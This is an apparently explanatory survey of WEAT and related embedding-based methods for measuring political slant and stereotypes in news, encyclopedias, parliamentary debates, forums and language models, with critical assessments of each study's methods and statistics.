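The test's main drawback is computing time, because 199 shuffles require 398 extra models. Training them would take 11 days at the 40 minutes per model that Vallebueno and colleagues needed for a century of American texts, though a model of a single newspaper trains much faster. Resampling each newspaper's articles separately and combining the standard errors, as above, is a quicker approximation.

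A low p-value would show that the gap depends on which newspaper the articles come from. The cause could be the newspapers' attitudes to the parties or a difference in subject matter. Shuffling articles only within sections, so that business articles replace business articles, removes some of this ambiguity.

### Social stereotypes in partisan news

Many studies that run WEAT on political text compare how strong stereotypes about women, ethnic groups or religions are in liberal and conservative text. They don't measure favour towards a party. A newspaper could strongly associate women with family and still treat both parties evenly, so a stereotype score is at most indirect evidence of slant.

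Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news outlets, mostly from 2010 to 2021. They used ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning, to pool the articles into a liberal corpus (285,398 articles), a neutral one (89,675) and a conservative one (145,725). They then ran WEAT proper on vectors from four algorithms:

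- word2vec;
- a "frequency-agnostic" model, trained so that a second network cannot tell rare words from common ones by their vectors;
- the language model BERT, trained further on the articles;
- BERT's vectors for a word in each sentence where it occurs, averaged into one.

The table gives the liberal score first and the conservative score second. The similarity column shows how well the cosines agree with human ratings of word pairs in MEN, a standard test. The other columns give effect sizes for the association of men and women with career and family, of European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and of Christianity and Islam with pleasant and unpleasant words.

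| Algorithm | Similarity | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.04 / −0.03 | −0.15 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.30 / −0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 1.17 / 1.18 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.44 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

The choice of embedding algorithm affects the scores more than the outlets' politics does. On the same conservative articles, the religion score ranges from −0.30 to 1.18 depending on the algorithm, while the scores for liberal and conservative text differ by at most 0.60 under any one algorithm. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that exact WEAT values mean little and that only comparisons within one algorithm are useful. But the algorithms disagree on those comparisons too, with two showing a markedly stronger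 religious stereotype in liberal text and the other two showing almost no difference.

The word2vec row is not a fair test of word2vec, because similarity scores near zero mean that the vectors contain almost no information about meaning. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the corpus may be too small, but Spinde and colleagues got correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 on the same similarity test with word2vec vectors trained on single outlets. A fault in the training or the evaluation seems more likely. The study is therefore weak evidence that the newer algorithms are better, though it is a good argument for checking word similarity before running any WEAT.

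The averaged BERT vectors do best on similarity, but their liberal and conservative scores are never more than 0.04 apart. Both sets of vectors come from the same language model, which had already learned general associations from other text. Those associations may hide differences between the outlets, or the outlets may differ very little.

Spliethöver and colleagues had to judge the algorithms without knowing how biased the articles were. They relied on psychological research that finds more prejudice among conservatives, and rated an algorithm higher the further the conservative score exceeded the liberal one. (Their written prediction reverses the signs, giving liberal text positive values, but the scoring rule matches the usual direction of WEAT and their own conclusions.) This method assumes that newspaper articles contain the stereotypes held by people who share the newspaper's politics,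 and it rewards inaccurate results if they don't.

They also trained averaged BERT vectors for each year. Over the 12 years, the gender association fell slightly, while the associations for ethnicity and religion rose in both liberal and conservative text. AllSides doesn't provide past ratings, so each outlet has its current label throughout, even if its politics changed.

*Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings* (Knoche, Popović and colleagues, 2019) used WEAT to compare online encyclopedias with different ideologies. According to Spliethöver and colleagues' summary, all of them had similar gender, racial and religious biases, but to varying degrees. *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias* found that the stereotypical associations of family and science words in Wikipedia seemed to have weakened since 2006, but the changes were no more extreme than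 those for random sets of words. A trend in a party's score also needs to be compared with changes for random words, because vectors trained on different years will differ even for unrelated words.

### Screening synthetic training text

Developers now also use WEAT to check text that language models generate to train other models. *BhashaKritika* generated about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. To check the Hindi text for stereotypes about caste, gender, race, religion and region, the team trained fastText vectors on a million samples of each style of writing, such as textbooks, blog posts or stories, and ran WEAT on the vectors.

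The religion test, which compared Hindu and Muslim terms, gave effect sizes of 1.30 in textbook-style text, 1.39 in blog posts and 1.73 in how-to guides. The gender test reached 1.58 in stories. These tests measure stereotypes, not favour towards a party, although attitudes to Hindus and Muslims matter in Indian politics.

The team reports that its pipeline reduces bias, citing a drop in the effect size for religion from 1.43 in the source web documents to 1.14 in the textbook-style text generated from them. In a small experiment, the team also replaced about 20 stereotyped passages per target word with passages that reversed the stereotype, and the effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29.

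But the same kind of text, Hindi textbook-style writing, has three different starting values in these tests (1.30, 1.34 and 1.14). A change of 0.05 is small compared with that spread, and smaller than the standard deviation of 0.12 that Brunet and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed of a GloVe model. The drop from 1.43 to 1.14 is more convincing, but the team would need several training runs on each side of the comparison to establish it.

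### Individual authors on an extremist forum

Pooling text from many authors hides the differences between them. A forum could have a hostile score because every member is mildly hostile or because a few members are extremely hostile. Bento and colleagues designed POLAR to tell these cases apart by giving each author a vector. They add a made-up word, unique to each author, to the start of that author's posts, then train BERT further until the word's vector reflects what the author writes. They compute each author's score with the WEFAT formula, using the author's vector in place of a target word's. To get a p-value, they shuffle the attribute words between A and B, so the test is related to WEAT's but not identical to it.

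On Twitter, the method clearly works for one purpose, telling bots from humans. In a collection of 1,140 automated and 1,140 human accounts, scoring each account on a single contrast between the vocabulary of financial scams and that of daily life would rank a random bot above a random human 96 percent of the time.

The political application used 10,568 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 2,082 of its users. These are the average scores, with the share of users who were individually significant:

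| Contrast | Average score | Significant users |
|---|---|---|
| Racial slurs / neutral terms | 1.33 | 100% |
| Gender slurs / respectful terms | 1.32 | 100% |
| Incel jargon / relationship terms | 1.23 | 100% |
| LGBTQ slurs / neutral terms | 0.71 | 100% |
| Violence / peace | 0.26 | 0% |
| Toxicity / civility | 0.03 | 0% |
| Negative / positive sentiment | −0.78 | 100% |

In the last column, each contrast is significant for either all 2,082 users or none, even though they average only about five sentences each. That is a bad sign for a method meant to reveal differences between authors. Most likely, the users' vectors are nearly the same and the test is measuring something they share, such as the starting model or the way it handles rare words like slurs. The sentiment result is also odd because a negative score puts every user on a white supremacist forum closer to positive words than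 to negative ones. Bento and colleagues didn't run the slur contrasts on ordinary users, so there is no way to tell how much of the 1.33 is due to the forum.

The average vectors of the two word lists in each contrast point in fairly similar directions. The cosines between them are 0.78 to 0.87, which correspond to angles of only about 30 to 39 degrees, yet the paper describes the lists as strongly separated because of these cosines.

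Bento and colleagues also report a "rightward drift" among the forum's users as they post more. "Rightward" here means toward the slurs on a graph's horizontal axis, not toward the political right. The graph highlights users selected for having the fastest drift. The fastest movers among 2,000 users would show a drift even if all the scores changed at random, so the graph doesn't show how the typical user changed. The average change over all users would have been more informative.

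### German parliamentary debates

Walter and colleagues measured a prejudice, antisemitism, and a political preference, anti-communism, in German parliamentary debates. They trained separate word2vec vectors, with 200 dimensions and a window of five words, for eight periods between 1867 and 2020. The period from 1933 to 1942 had too little text. They ran the standard WEAT, comparing Christian with Jewish terms for antisemitism and conservative with communist terms for anti-communism.

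The antisemitism test used seven pairs of attribute lists, covering general sentiment, patriotism, economics, conspiracy, religion, race and ethics. The average effect size rose from the first period (1867 to 1890) to a peak in the Weimar Republic (1918 to 1933). After the war it fell, apart from a slight rise between 1982 and 1998, and ended below its starting level. This matches the usual historical account. The Jewish terms also include "Israel" and "Israelis", which after 1948 would often come up in debates about war. Including them should have raised the measured bias in later periods, so it cannot explain the fall.

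The lists that make up the average gave different results. The score for patriotism fell over time, but the score for general sentiment stayed about the same, even after 1949. Walter and colleagues attribute the steady sentiment score to the parliament's debates about the Holocaust, which bring Jewish terms close to words for death and murder without any hostility towards Jews.

The results for anti-communism are much less reliable because Walter and colleagues changed the word lists in 1949. They wanted to keep up with changes in the language, but the new lists make communism look worse whatever the speakers said. The communist list lost "Gerechtigkeit" ("justice"), "Solidarität" ("solidarity") and "Freiheit" ("freedom"), and gained "Diktatur" ("dictatorship"). "Diktatur" is also on the list of negative propaganda words, so the test partly compares that word with itself. The conservative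 list gained "Wohlstand" ("prosperity") and "Stabilität" ("stability"). Removing "Armut" ("poverty") from the communist list works in the other direction, but it is only one word. The average score peaks in the first period with the new lists, 1949 to 1969. The Cold War and the change of lists are both plausible reasons. Running both versions on the periods either side of 1949 would show how much the lists contribute.

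The corpora also differ in text quality and in who was speaking. The older debates are scans, and 23 percent of the lines in a sample had at least one recognition error, while the later debates were digital from the start. Communist parties had speakers only in the Weimar period and in the years after 1949, and the corpus includes their own speeches about communism. The original data include each speaker's party, so a researcher could train vectors on one party's speeches and track its attitude to another.

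For the small corpus of 1933 to 1942, Walter and colleagues designed the Co-occurrence Bias Test. It has three steps:

1. Build a network of words in which the link between two words is their pointwise mutual information, with negative values set to zero.
2. Give every positive attribute word a score of 1 and every negative one a score of 0, then find scores for all other words such that each is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.
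3. Compare the average scores of the two target lists with a t-test.

If a politician's name has a link of strength 3 to "honest" and one of strength 1 to "corrupt", and no other links, its score is 3/4, or 0.75. A name with no direct link to any attribute word still gets a score through the words it does occur with, which partly makes up for the main weakness of simple co-occurrence counts.

The test generally agreed with WEAT on antisemitism, though with fewer significant results. It doesn't fully solve the problem of small corpora, because two rare words that appear together once by chance get a very high mutual information score. For 1933 to 1942, Walter and colleagues included words that occur only twice. They also report that the new test finds less bias than WEAT, but this comparison has no clear meaning because one result is a t-statistic and the other an effect size.

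### Favour towards a party in American news

Rozado and al-Gharbi come closest to measuring slant in the ordinary sense. Using 27 million articles from 47 American news outlets, they trained separate word2vec vectors for each outlet and each five-year interval from 1975 to 2019. They tested whether each outlet associates positive words with one political side and negative words with the other.

Their score is very similar to WEAT. They average the vectors for one side ("conservative", "right-leaning"), subtract the average for the other side ("liberal", "left-leaning"), and take the cosine between each sentiment word and the resulting direction. In their validation tests, they correlate these cosines with the words' positive or negative labels. If the two sentiment lists are the same length and the averages use vectors scaled to length 1, this correlation is exactly half of the d that WEAT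 would give with political terms as attributes and sentiment words as targets, so it shares d's limitations.

Rozado and al-Gharbi found that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both tend to associate positive words with their own side and negative words with the other. The outlets' scores correlated at more than 0.7 with human ratings of their ideology, which is good evidence that the method measures something political. The correlation also avoids the problem of testing outlets two at a time, where about 54 of the 1,081 possible pairs of 47 outlets would differ significantly at the 5 percent level by chance. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation between outlets unexplained, so it doesn't make a single outlet's score reliable.

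Two other findings need more caution. Outlets rated centrist had associations like those of left-leaning outlets, but milder. This could mean that the centre of American journalism leans left. It could also reflect who was in power, since a Republican was president for three of the five years from 2015 to 2019, and even a neutral outlet may print more bad news about the president's side. The study also suggests that polarisation increased over time, but most outlets have few old articles online, and only some archives go back to the 1970s. The early intervals therefore cover a different set of outlets from the later ones, and the trend would be more convincing if it held for a fixed set.

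Rozado and al-Gharbi prepared their data better than many studies do. Their vectors did about as well as popular published ones on standard tests of word similarity and analogy. In the *New York Times* vectors for 2015 to 2019, senators' names also generally fell on their own party's side of an axis between the two parties.

To share copyrighted articles without making them readable, the researchers removed common words and scrambled the rest within a sliding window of ten words. Vectors trained on the scrambled text gave similar results, so other researchers can use it in place of the original articles. The similarity also means that the method makes almost no use of word order. It treats "The Republicans accused the Democrats of lying" and "The Democrats accused the Republicans of lying" as practically the same sentence.

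### Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts studied how government censorship affects training data. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, reviews every edit before publication, and on sensitive pages it accepts only government media as sources. The Chinese-language Wikipedia has no such review, but the Chinese government has blocked it since 2015. Yang and Roberts used published word2vec vectors for both encyclopedias to compare how each uses the same words.

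In an ordinary WEAT, the target groups X and Y are different sets of words from one corpus. When the test compares Baidu Baike with Wikipedia, both groups contain the same words, such as those for democracy, with X's vectors taken from Baidu Baike and Y's from Wikipedia. The test statistic is the sum of the words' scores in Baidu Baike minus the sum of their scores in Wikipedia, and the permutation test randomly reassigns the words' vectors between the encyclopedias.

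Three Chinese speakers agreed on a central word for most topics. Yang and Roberts then took its 50 nearest neighbours in each encyclopedia and removed those that didn't fit. They used two pairs of attribute lists. One contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, following the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda about itself and the West. The other is a general dictionary of positive and negative words. The table gives the effect sizes, with asterisks where the one-sided p-value rounds to 0.05 or less. A negative effect size means that Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia:

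| Topic | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

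Yang and Roberts predicted the direction for every topic in advance, and 18 of the 20 effect sizes have the predicted sign. The test has no second group of words within each encyclopedia, so a general tendency of Baidu Baike's vectors towards positive or negative words would not cancel out. But such a tendency would shift all the topics in the same direction, and the results go in both directions. A comparison between Wikipedia and the party newspaper *People's Daily* gave similar results for most topics.

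The lists sometimes give different results. Baidu Baike places freedom closer to chaos than Wikipedia does, but not closer to negative words in general. This makes sense if censorship promotes a particular story about freedom rather than a general dislike of it. The result for dissidents and other denounced figures is harder to explain. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about them, and Wikipedia, though a sixteenth of the size, does have more links to two thirds of the 18 people. Sparse text would explain a score near zero, but not an effect size of 0.50 with a one-sided p-value of 0.99, which is as strong as a p-value of 0.01 in the opposite direction.

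The test also leaves out any word that censors have removed completely from one encyclopedia, because a word needs a vector in both to affect the score. Yang and Roberts dropped six words that were missing from one.

Yang and Roberts calculate their p-values with words as the sample, although many of the words are close neighbours whose vectors tend to vary together. Each encyclopedia has only one set of vectors, so the results can't be checked for how much they would change with another training run or a different selection of articles. Yang and Roberts used ready-made vectors, so they also couldn't match the corpora for size. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who writes for them.

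To test whether the differences have practical effects, they trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines but different vectors, and tried them on headlines about the same topics. With Baidu Baike's vectors, all three kinds of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and those about figures the Communist Party praises more positively. For headlines about the party itself, the difference was small and inconsistent, even though that topic had the largest effect size in the table. The size of d was therefore a poor guide to how much the vectors changed a classifier's judgements.

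### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Most of the latest comparisons of encyclopedias no longer use word vectors. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok, launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate the neutrality of each article in 1,394 pairs about members of governments.

All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias portrayed politicians favourably on the whole, but Grokipedia particularly favoured those on the economic right and was harder on social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. Comparing two articles about the same person largely controls for topic. It also gives a result for each politician, which WEAT cannot do because a single article is too short to train vectors on. But the models used as judges may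 have political leanings of their own, so Vlahos and colleagues looked for patterns in their ratings. Grok's lower neutrality rating for its own encyclopedia is hard to attribute to favouritism.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) instead uses a classifier made for political text. In one example, both encyclopedias describe Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signing a law against most abortions in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. Opponents of abortion prefer the term "pro-life", so its use is evidence of the author's politics. But it also fairly describes DeWine's position, and one phrase is not enough to justify near-certainty.

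## Sentence encoders and language models

A static embedding gives "conservative" the same vector in "a conservative estimate" and "the conservative candidate". Language models compute contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the two uses get different vectors. A language model can also give a vector to a whole phrase such as "death tax". But WEAT needs one vector for each item on its lists, and a language model gives the same item a different vector in each sentence.

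The early studies mostly used ELMo, BERT and the GPT models, all from 2018 and 2019. ELMo and BERT compute a word's vector using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, so its vectors depend only on the word itself and what comes before it. Its vector for "Labour" is therefore the same in "Labour lied about the figures" as in "Labour won the award". Because context affects the vectors, researchers have to choose which sentences to use, and whether to use the vector of the word or of the whole sentence. Many models also split rare words into pieces, so researchers have to decide how to combine the pieces' vectors.

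### Testing sentences instead of words

May and colleagues adapted WEAT to these models with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into short sentences designed to add almost no meaning, such as "This is Adam." and "Adam is a person." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the usual WEAT formulas then compare sentences. These are the effect sizes for three of the 2017 tests, with asterisks for results significant at the 1 percent level before correction for multiple testing:

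| Test | Input | Averaged GloVe vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Words | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers / insects | Sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American / African American names | Words | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60* | −0.11 |
| European American / African American names | Sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Men's / women's names, career and family | Words | 1.81* | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
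| Men's / women's names, career and family | Sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as evidence that the newer models are much less biased than GloVe, because they think SEAT, like WEAT, can detect bias but not show its absence. The flower test supports this view, since none of the three newer models significantly associates flowers with pleasantness when tested with single words. If a test misses an association that strong, its failure to separate two political parties is very weak evidence that a model has no slant.

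May and colleagues also found that sentences gave more significant results than words, but smaller effect sizes. This is probably partly because the templates multiply the sample. Each first name goes into eight sentences, so 32 names become 256 items, and the permutation test counts them all as independent. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the effect size on the first-names test fell from 0.52 for words to 0.32 for sentences, yet only the sentence result was significant. By the normal approximation, the p-values are about 0.02 for words and 0.0002 for sentences. Eight sentences about Adam contain little more information about names than one does, so a fairer test would keep all the sentences for a name together when shuffling the labels.

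Other results were inconsistent in ways that sample size can't explain. The maths and arts test and the science and arts test have lists of the same length and concern nearly the same stereotype. With BERT and sentences, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵ for the maths test and 0.14 for the science test. With GPT, it was 0.89 for maths and about 10⁻⁴ for science. On three tests of racial bias, p-values should rise as the lists get shorter, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to about 10⁻⁴.

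May and colleagues concluded that the models may not treat each word list as one coherent concept. They suggested this could be because the templates carry more meaning than intended, or because cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity in these models.

### A coding error and its consequences

Some of the ELMo results have a simpler explanation, which is a mistake in the original code. Husse and Spitz (2022) found it when they reran the test for *Mind Your Bias*. ELMo's software requires a list of words, but the code passed it a plain string of text. The program therefore computed vectors for single characters, such as "A", "d", "a" and "m" instead of "Adam" (*Mind Your Bias*, appendix).

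Fixing the error raised ELMo's effect size for sentences from 0.42 to 1.18 on the flower test, from −0.38 to 0.37 on the first-names test, and from −0.38 to 1.38 on the career test. So ELMo does have strong associations of the familiar kind. Husse and Spitz didn't rerun the other two race tests, so it isn't clear whether the odd order of the p-values would disappear. The error can't explain the discrepancies in BERT and GPT.

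Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, built on the same code and inherited the error. They also made a sensible change to the method, keeping the template sentences but using only the vector of the word of interest, because the rest of the sentence can hide a bias. Their 92 tests still gave mixed results. Of the tests on intersectional groups, such as Black women, 10 to 71 percent showed a significant effect in the expected direction, depending on the model.

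Husse and Spitz also found that word vectors gave larger and more often significant effects than sentence vectors. Across eight tests, the effect sizes from the two methods correlated at 0.84 in ELMo but −0.44 in BERT, so in BERT the choice of method also affects which biases appear strongest. Small changes in the setup can matter as much. On the career test with BERT and sentence vectors, the effect size was −0.34 in the original study and 1.05 in the replication. Husse and Spitz call their BERT results "slightly diverging" and attribute the differences to a cleaned-up set of templates and a different version of the model. But this change is large, and a researcher comparing newspapers could easily mistake one that size for a political difference.

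### Sampling many contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates and took sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

1. For each target and attribute word, pick one Reddit sentence that contains it and compute the word's vector in that sentence.
2. Calculate the ordinary WEAT effect size d from these vectors.
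3. Repeat with new sentences, 10,000 times in all.
4. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

The average uses a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool trials whose true effects may differ:

combined effect size = sum of vᵢdᵢ / sum of vᵢ

The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one for the uncertainty of that single WEAT and one for the real variation between draws, so less precise draws count for less.

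The spread of the 10,000 values is the most useful part of the result because it shows how much an association depends on context. If the effect sizes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 27 percent will be negative, which reverses the association. A study that used one fixed set of sentences could have produced any of these values. Guo and Caliskan regard the template results of Tan and Celis as individual samples from such a wide distribution.

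CEAT's p-value is much less useful. The test divides the combined effect size by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of draws grows. If each effect size has a total variance of 0.25, then 100 draws give a standard error of 0.05 and 10,000 draws give 0.005. A combined effect size of 0.02 would be nowhere near significant in the first case and highly significant in the second, with the same model and words. Guo and Caliskan describe the draws as independent WEATs, but every draw reuses the same word lists, so further draws don't show how the result would change with other words.

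Their finding that all the pooled biases were significant is therefore less impressive than it sounds. When Husse and Spitz repeated the test with five models, every result was significant at the 1 percent level except those for gender in BLOOM, an open model released in 2022. One of the significant results, for BERT on mental and physical diseases, had an effect size of 0.02.

Guo and Caliskan also ranked ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2, and noted that the models whose vectors adapt most to context had the least bias. Husse and Spitz saw no such pattern after adding two newer models, BLOOM and OPT.

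### When all vectors point the same way

GPT-2's vectors nearly all point in the same direction, a property called anisotropy that is common in language models. Ono and colleagues measured it by averaging the cosines between 2,000 randomly sampled vectors from each model. The average was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT, 0.95 in RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and 0.997 in GPT-2.

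A few directions with very large variance can dominate the cosine similarities, and those directions may have little to do with meaning. In GPT-2's original vectors, weapons came out as more pleasant than musical instruments, with an effect size (d) of −0.87. A loss of contrast between the scores would not by itself change d, which does not depend on their scale.

Ono and colleagues correct for this with whitening. They take up to 100,000 vectors from a reference text, WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. They then transform the vector x of each word in the test:

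z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors have in common. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so that no direction dominates. Suppose two words have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) after the subtraction, and the variance is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinates by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

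Ono and colleagues chose ZCA, one of several kinds of whitening, because it moves the vectors as little as possible. The choice doesn't affect WEAT, because the other kinds give the same vectors apart from a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change cosines.

They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, before and after whitening:

| Result at the 5 percent level | Number of tests (of 70) |
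|---|---|
| Significance unchanged | 48 |
| Significant only before whitening | 12 |
| Significant only after whitening | 10 |

The best argument for whitening comes from the tests with an obvious right answer. Whitening moved GPT-2's effect size for instruments and weapons from −0.87 to 1.05, and raised the rank correlation between its cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one standard set of word pairs. GPT-2's original cosines were clearly a poor measure of meaning.

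The case is weaker for static embeddings, which most studies of slant use. Only one of GloVe's three race tests lost significance, with its effect size falling from 0.95 to 0.24. This GloVe model was smaller than the one in the 2017 study. Eight of the 12 results that disappeared were on race tests, and Ono and colleagues don't know why. The degree of anisotropy also doesn't predict the number of changes in significance well. RoBERTa had only one change out of ten, while word2vec, the least anisotropic of the seven models, had three.

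Whitening also requires the researcher to choose a reference text, and a different text would give a different μ and Σ. Ono and colleagues list this as a limitation and haven't tested how much it matters. The choice could matter a good deal for measuring slant. If a researcher whitens a fiercely partisan newspaper's vectors using that newspaper's own text, the direction that separates the parties may be among those with the largest variance, and whitening would shrink differences along that direction. Using one neutral reference text for every newspaper avoids this but may leave some of the distortion in place. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening, which is the safest course until someone has tested several reference texts.

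BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also old and small by current standards. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer open models (two versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and avoided cosine similarity because of anisotropy. They trained a linear classifier to separate the 25 pleasant from the 25 unpleasant words of the 2017 study, then measured how far other vectors extend along the direction it learned.

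Pleasantness scores from this direction had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with human ratings when each word was represented by its last piece. The correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.71 with the first piece, probably because these models, like GPT-2, compute that piece's vector before processing the rest of the word. Few studies of slant check their pleasantness scores against human ratings, although this would be easy to do for static vectors too.

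None of these methods works on a model whose developer doesn't release its vectors. Guo and Caliskan had to leave out GPT-3 for this reason.

### The newspaper, the training data and the model

Vectors that a researcher trains from scratch on one newspaper contain only that newspaper's associations, plus whatever the algorithm adds. If the researcher instead runs BERT on the newspaper's sentences and averages the vectors for each party's name, the result mixes the newspaper's treatment of the party with what BERT had already learned from books and the English Wikipedia. (Spliethöver and colleagues' averaged BERT vectors may have had this problem.)

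Swapping the parties' names in the newspaper's sentences roughly separates the effect of the names from the effect of the surrounding text. Suppose that party X's name scores 0.075 higher than party Y's in the original sentences, and 0.045 higher when each name appears in the other's sentences. If the two effects simply add up, the names account for (0.075 + 0.045) / 2 = 0.06 of the original gap and the newspaper's sentences for the other 0.015. The effects may not add up in a language model, and a sentence about "the prime minister's party" still reveals which party it describes after the swap. But if most of the gap stays with the names, it is poor evidence about the newspaper.

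Developers usually train a chat model further after pre-training to change how it answers, so an association in its vectors may never affect its answers, or may affect them only for certain requests. A WEAT score could therefore describe the newspaper, the pre-training data or the model's behaviour, and researchers should specify which one they intend to measure.

### Ideology in Reddit forums

In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze avoided part of this problem. They used the same BERT model for every text and compared the same words, so any difference between two forums' vectors for "abortion" has to come from the sentences around the word.

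They used the comments in Reddit's political forums from 2013 to 2019. For each year they took 1,000 political terms, such as "abortion" and "social security", and averaged BERT's vectors for each term in each forum. They also built a network that linked forums with many users in common. They assumed that linked forums tend to share an ideology, and looked for the part of the vectors that best predicts the links. The method rotates the vectors, then drops as many dimensions as it can without making the predictions worse.

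Between 6 and 19 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the year, held almost all the information useful for prediction. On terms and links kept out of training, the reduced vectors scored 0.692 on average and the full vectors 0.698, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These scores also suggest that even the full vectors didn't hold a great deal of useful information.

To interpret these dimensions, Hofmann and colleagues tested which pairs of opposites the dimensions captured most strongly. Pairs that express judgements, such as "moral" and "immoral" or "biased" and "impartial", ranked high, while "north" and "south" ranked low. They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell a term's vector in a socialist forum from its vector in a conservative one. With the reduced vectors, accuracy fell from 95 percent in 2013 to 62 percent in 2019. After 2016, the same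 dimensions separated supporters and opponents of Donald Trump more clearly than they separated left and right.

Left and right still wrote differently in 2019, when the full vectors distinguished the two forums 84 percent of the time. The method finds whatever divides the network most in a given year, so its dimensions are not a fixed political scale. The links can also reflect shared interests, or even hostility, as when users visit a rival forum to argue. The method can show that two forums write about abortion differently, but its result has no favourable or unfavourable end, so a researcher who wants to know which party a forum favours still needs something like WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words.

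### Job advertisements and chat models

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) combined WEAT with a test of behaviour. They wrote 40 job advertisements with the help of a language model. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the rest used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six open chat models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, then played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to candidates who differed only in gender.

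Women received an average of 6.72 for the agentic jobs and 7.53 for the communal ones, a significant difference. For men the averages were 6.85 and 7.11, and the difference was not significant.

For the WEAT, Kitahara and Yamaguchi used the advertisements themselves as targets and the male and female terms from the 2017 study as attributes. They took the vectors from Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, two models designed to turn text into vectors rather than to chat. In both models, the agentic advertisements were more strongly associated with the male terms, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

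This is good evidence that the two embedding models associate this kind of advertisement with men more than they do the communal kind. It can't show why the chat models gave women lower ratings, since those models didn't produce the vectors. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge this and call the WEAT result indirect evidence. But they write that the communal advertisements must lie closer to the female terms "by construction", which is wrong, since both kinds of advertisement could lie closer to the male terms.

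Job titles allow a more direct comparison between the vectors and the chat models' behaviour, and the two did not match. In Gemma-embedding, the WEAT effect size was larger for titles alone (1.42) than for full descriptions (1.01). But when the chat models saw only the titles, the kind of advertisement made no significant difference to their ratings of women or men. When they saw only the descriptions, the gap for women was 0.69 points and clearly significant.

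## What the score tracks outside the vectors

A WEAT result describes vectors, but researchers nearly always use it to support a claim about something else. In a study of slant, there are four claims to keep apart:

| Claim | In the invented newspaper | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors hold an association | Party X's words lie closer to pleasant words than party Y's do | The test itself, with checks on word lists and training |
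| The text contains the association | The newspaper prints party X's names in more pleasant company | Co-occurrence counts, shuffled text, a sample of sentences |
| The authors favour a side | The journalists present party X more kindly than the facts require | A reading of what the sentences assert |
| Readers or AI systems are affected | People, or software trained on the newspaper, treat party X better | Experiments on people or tests of the software |

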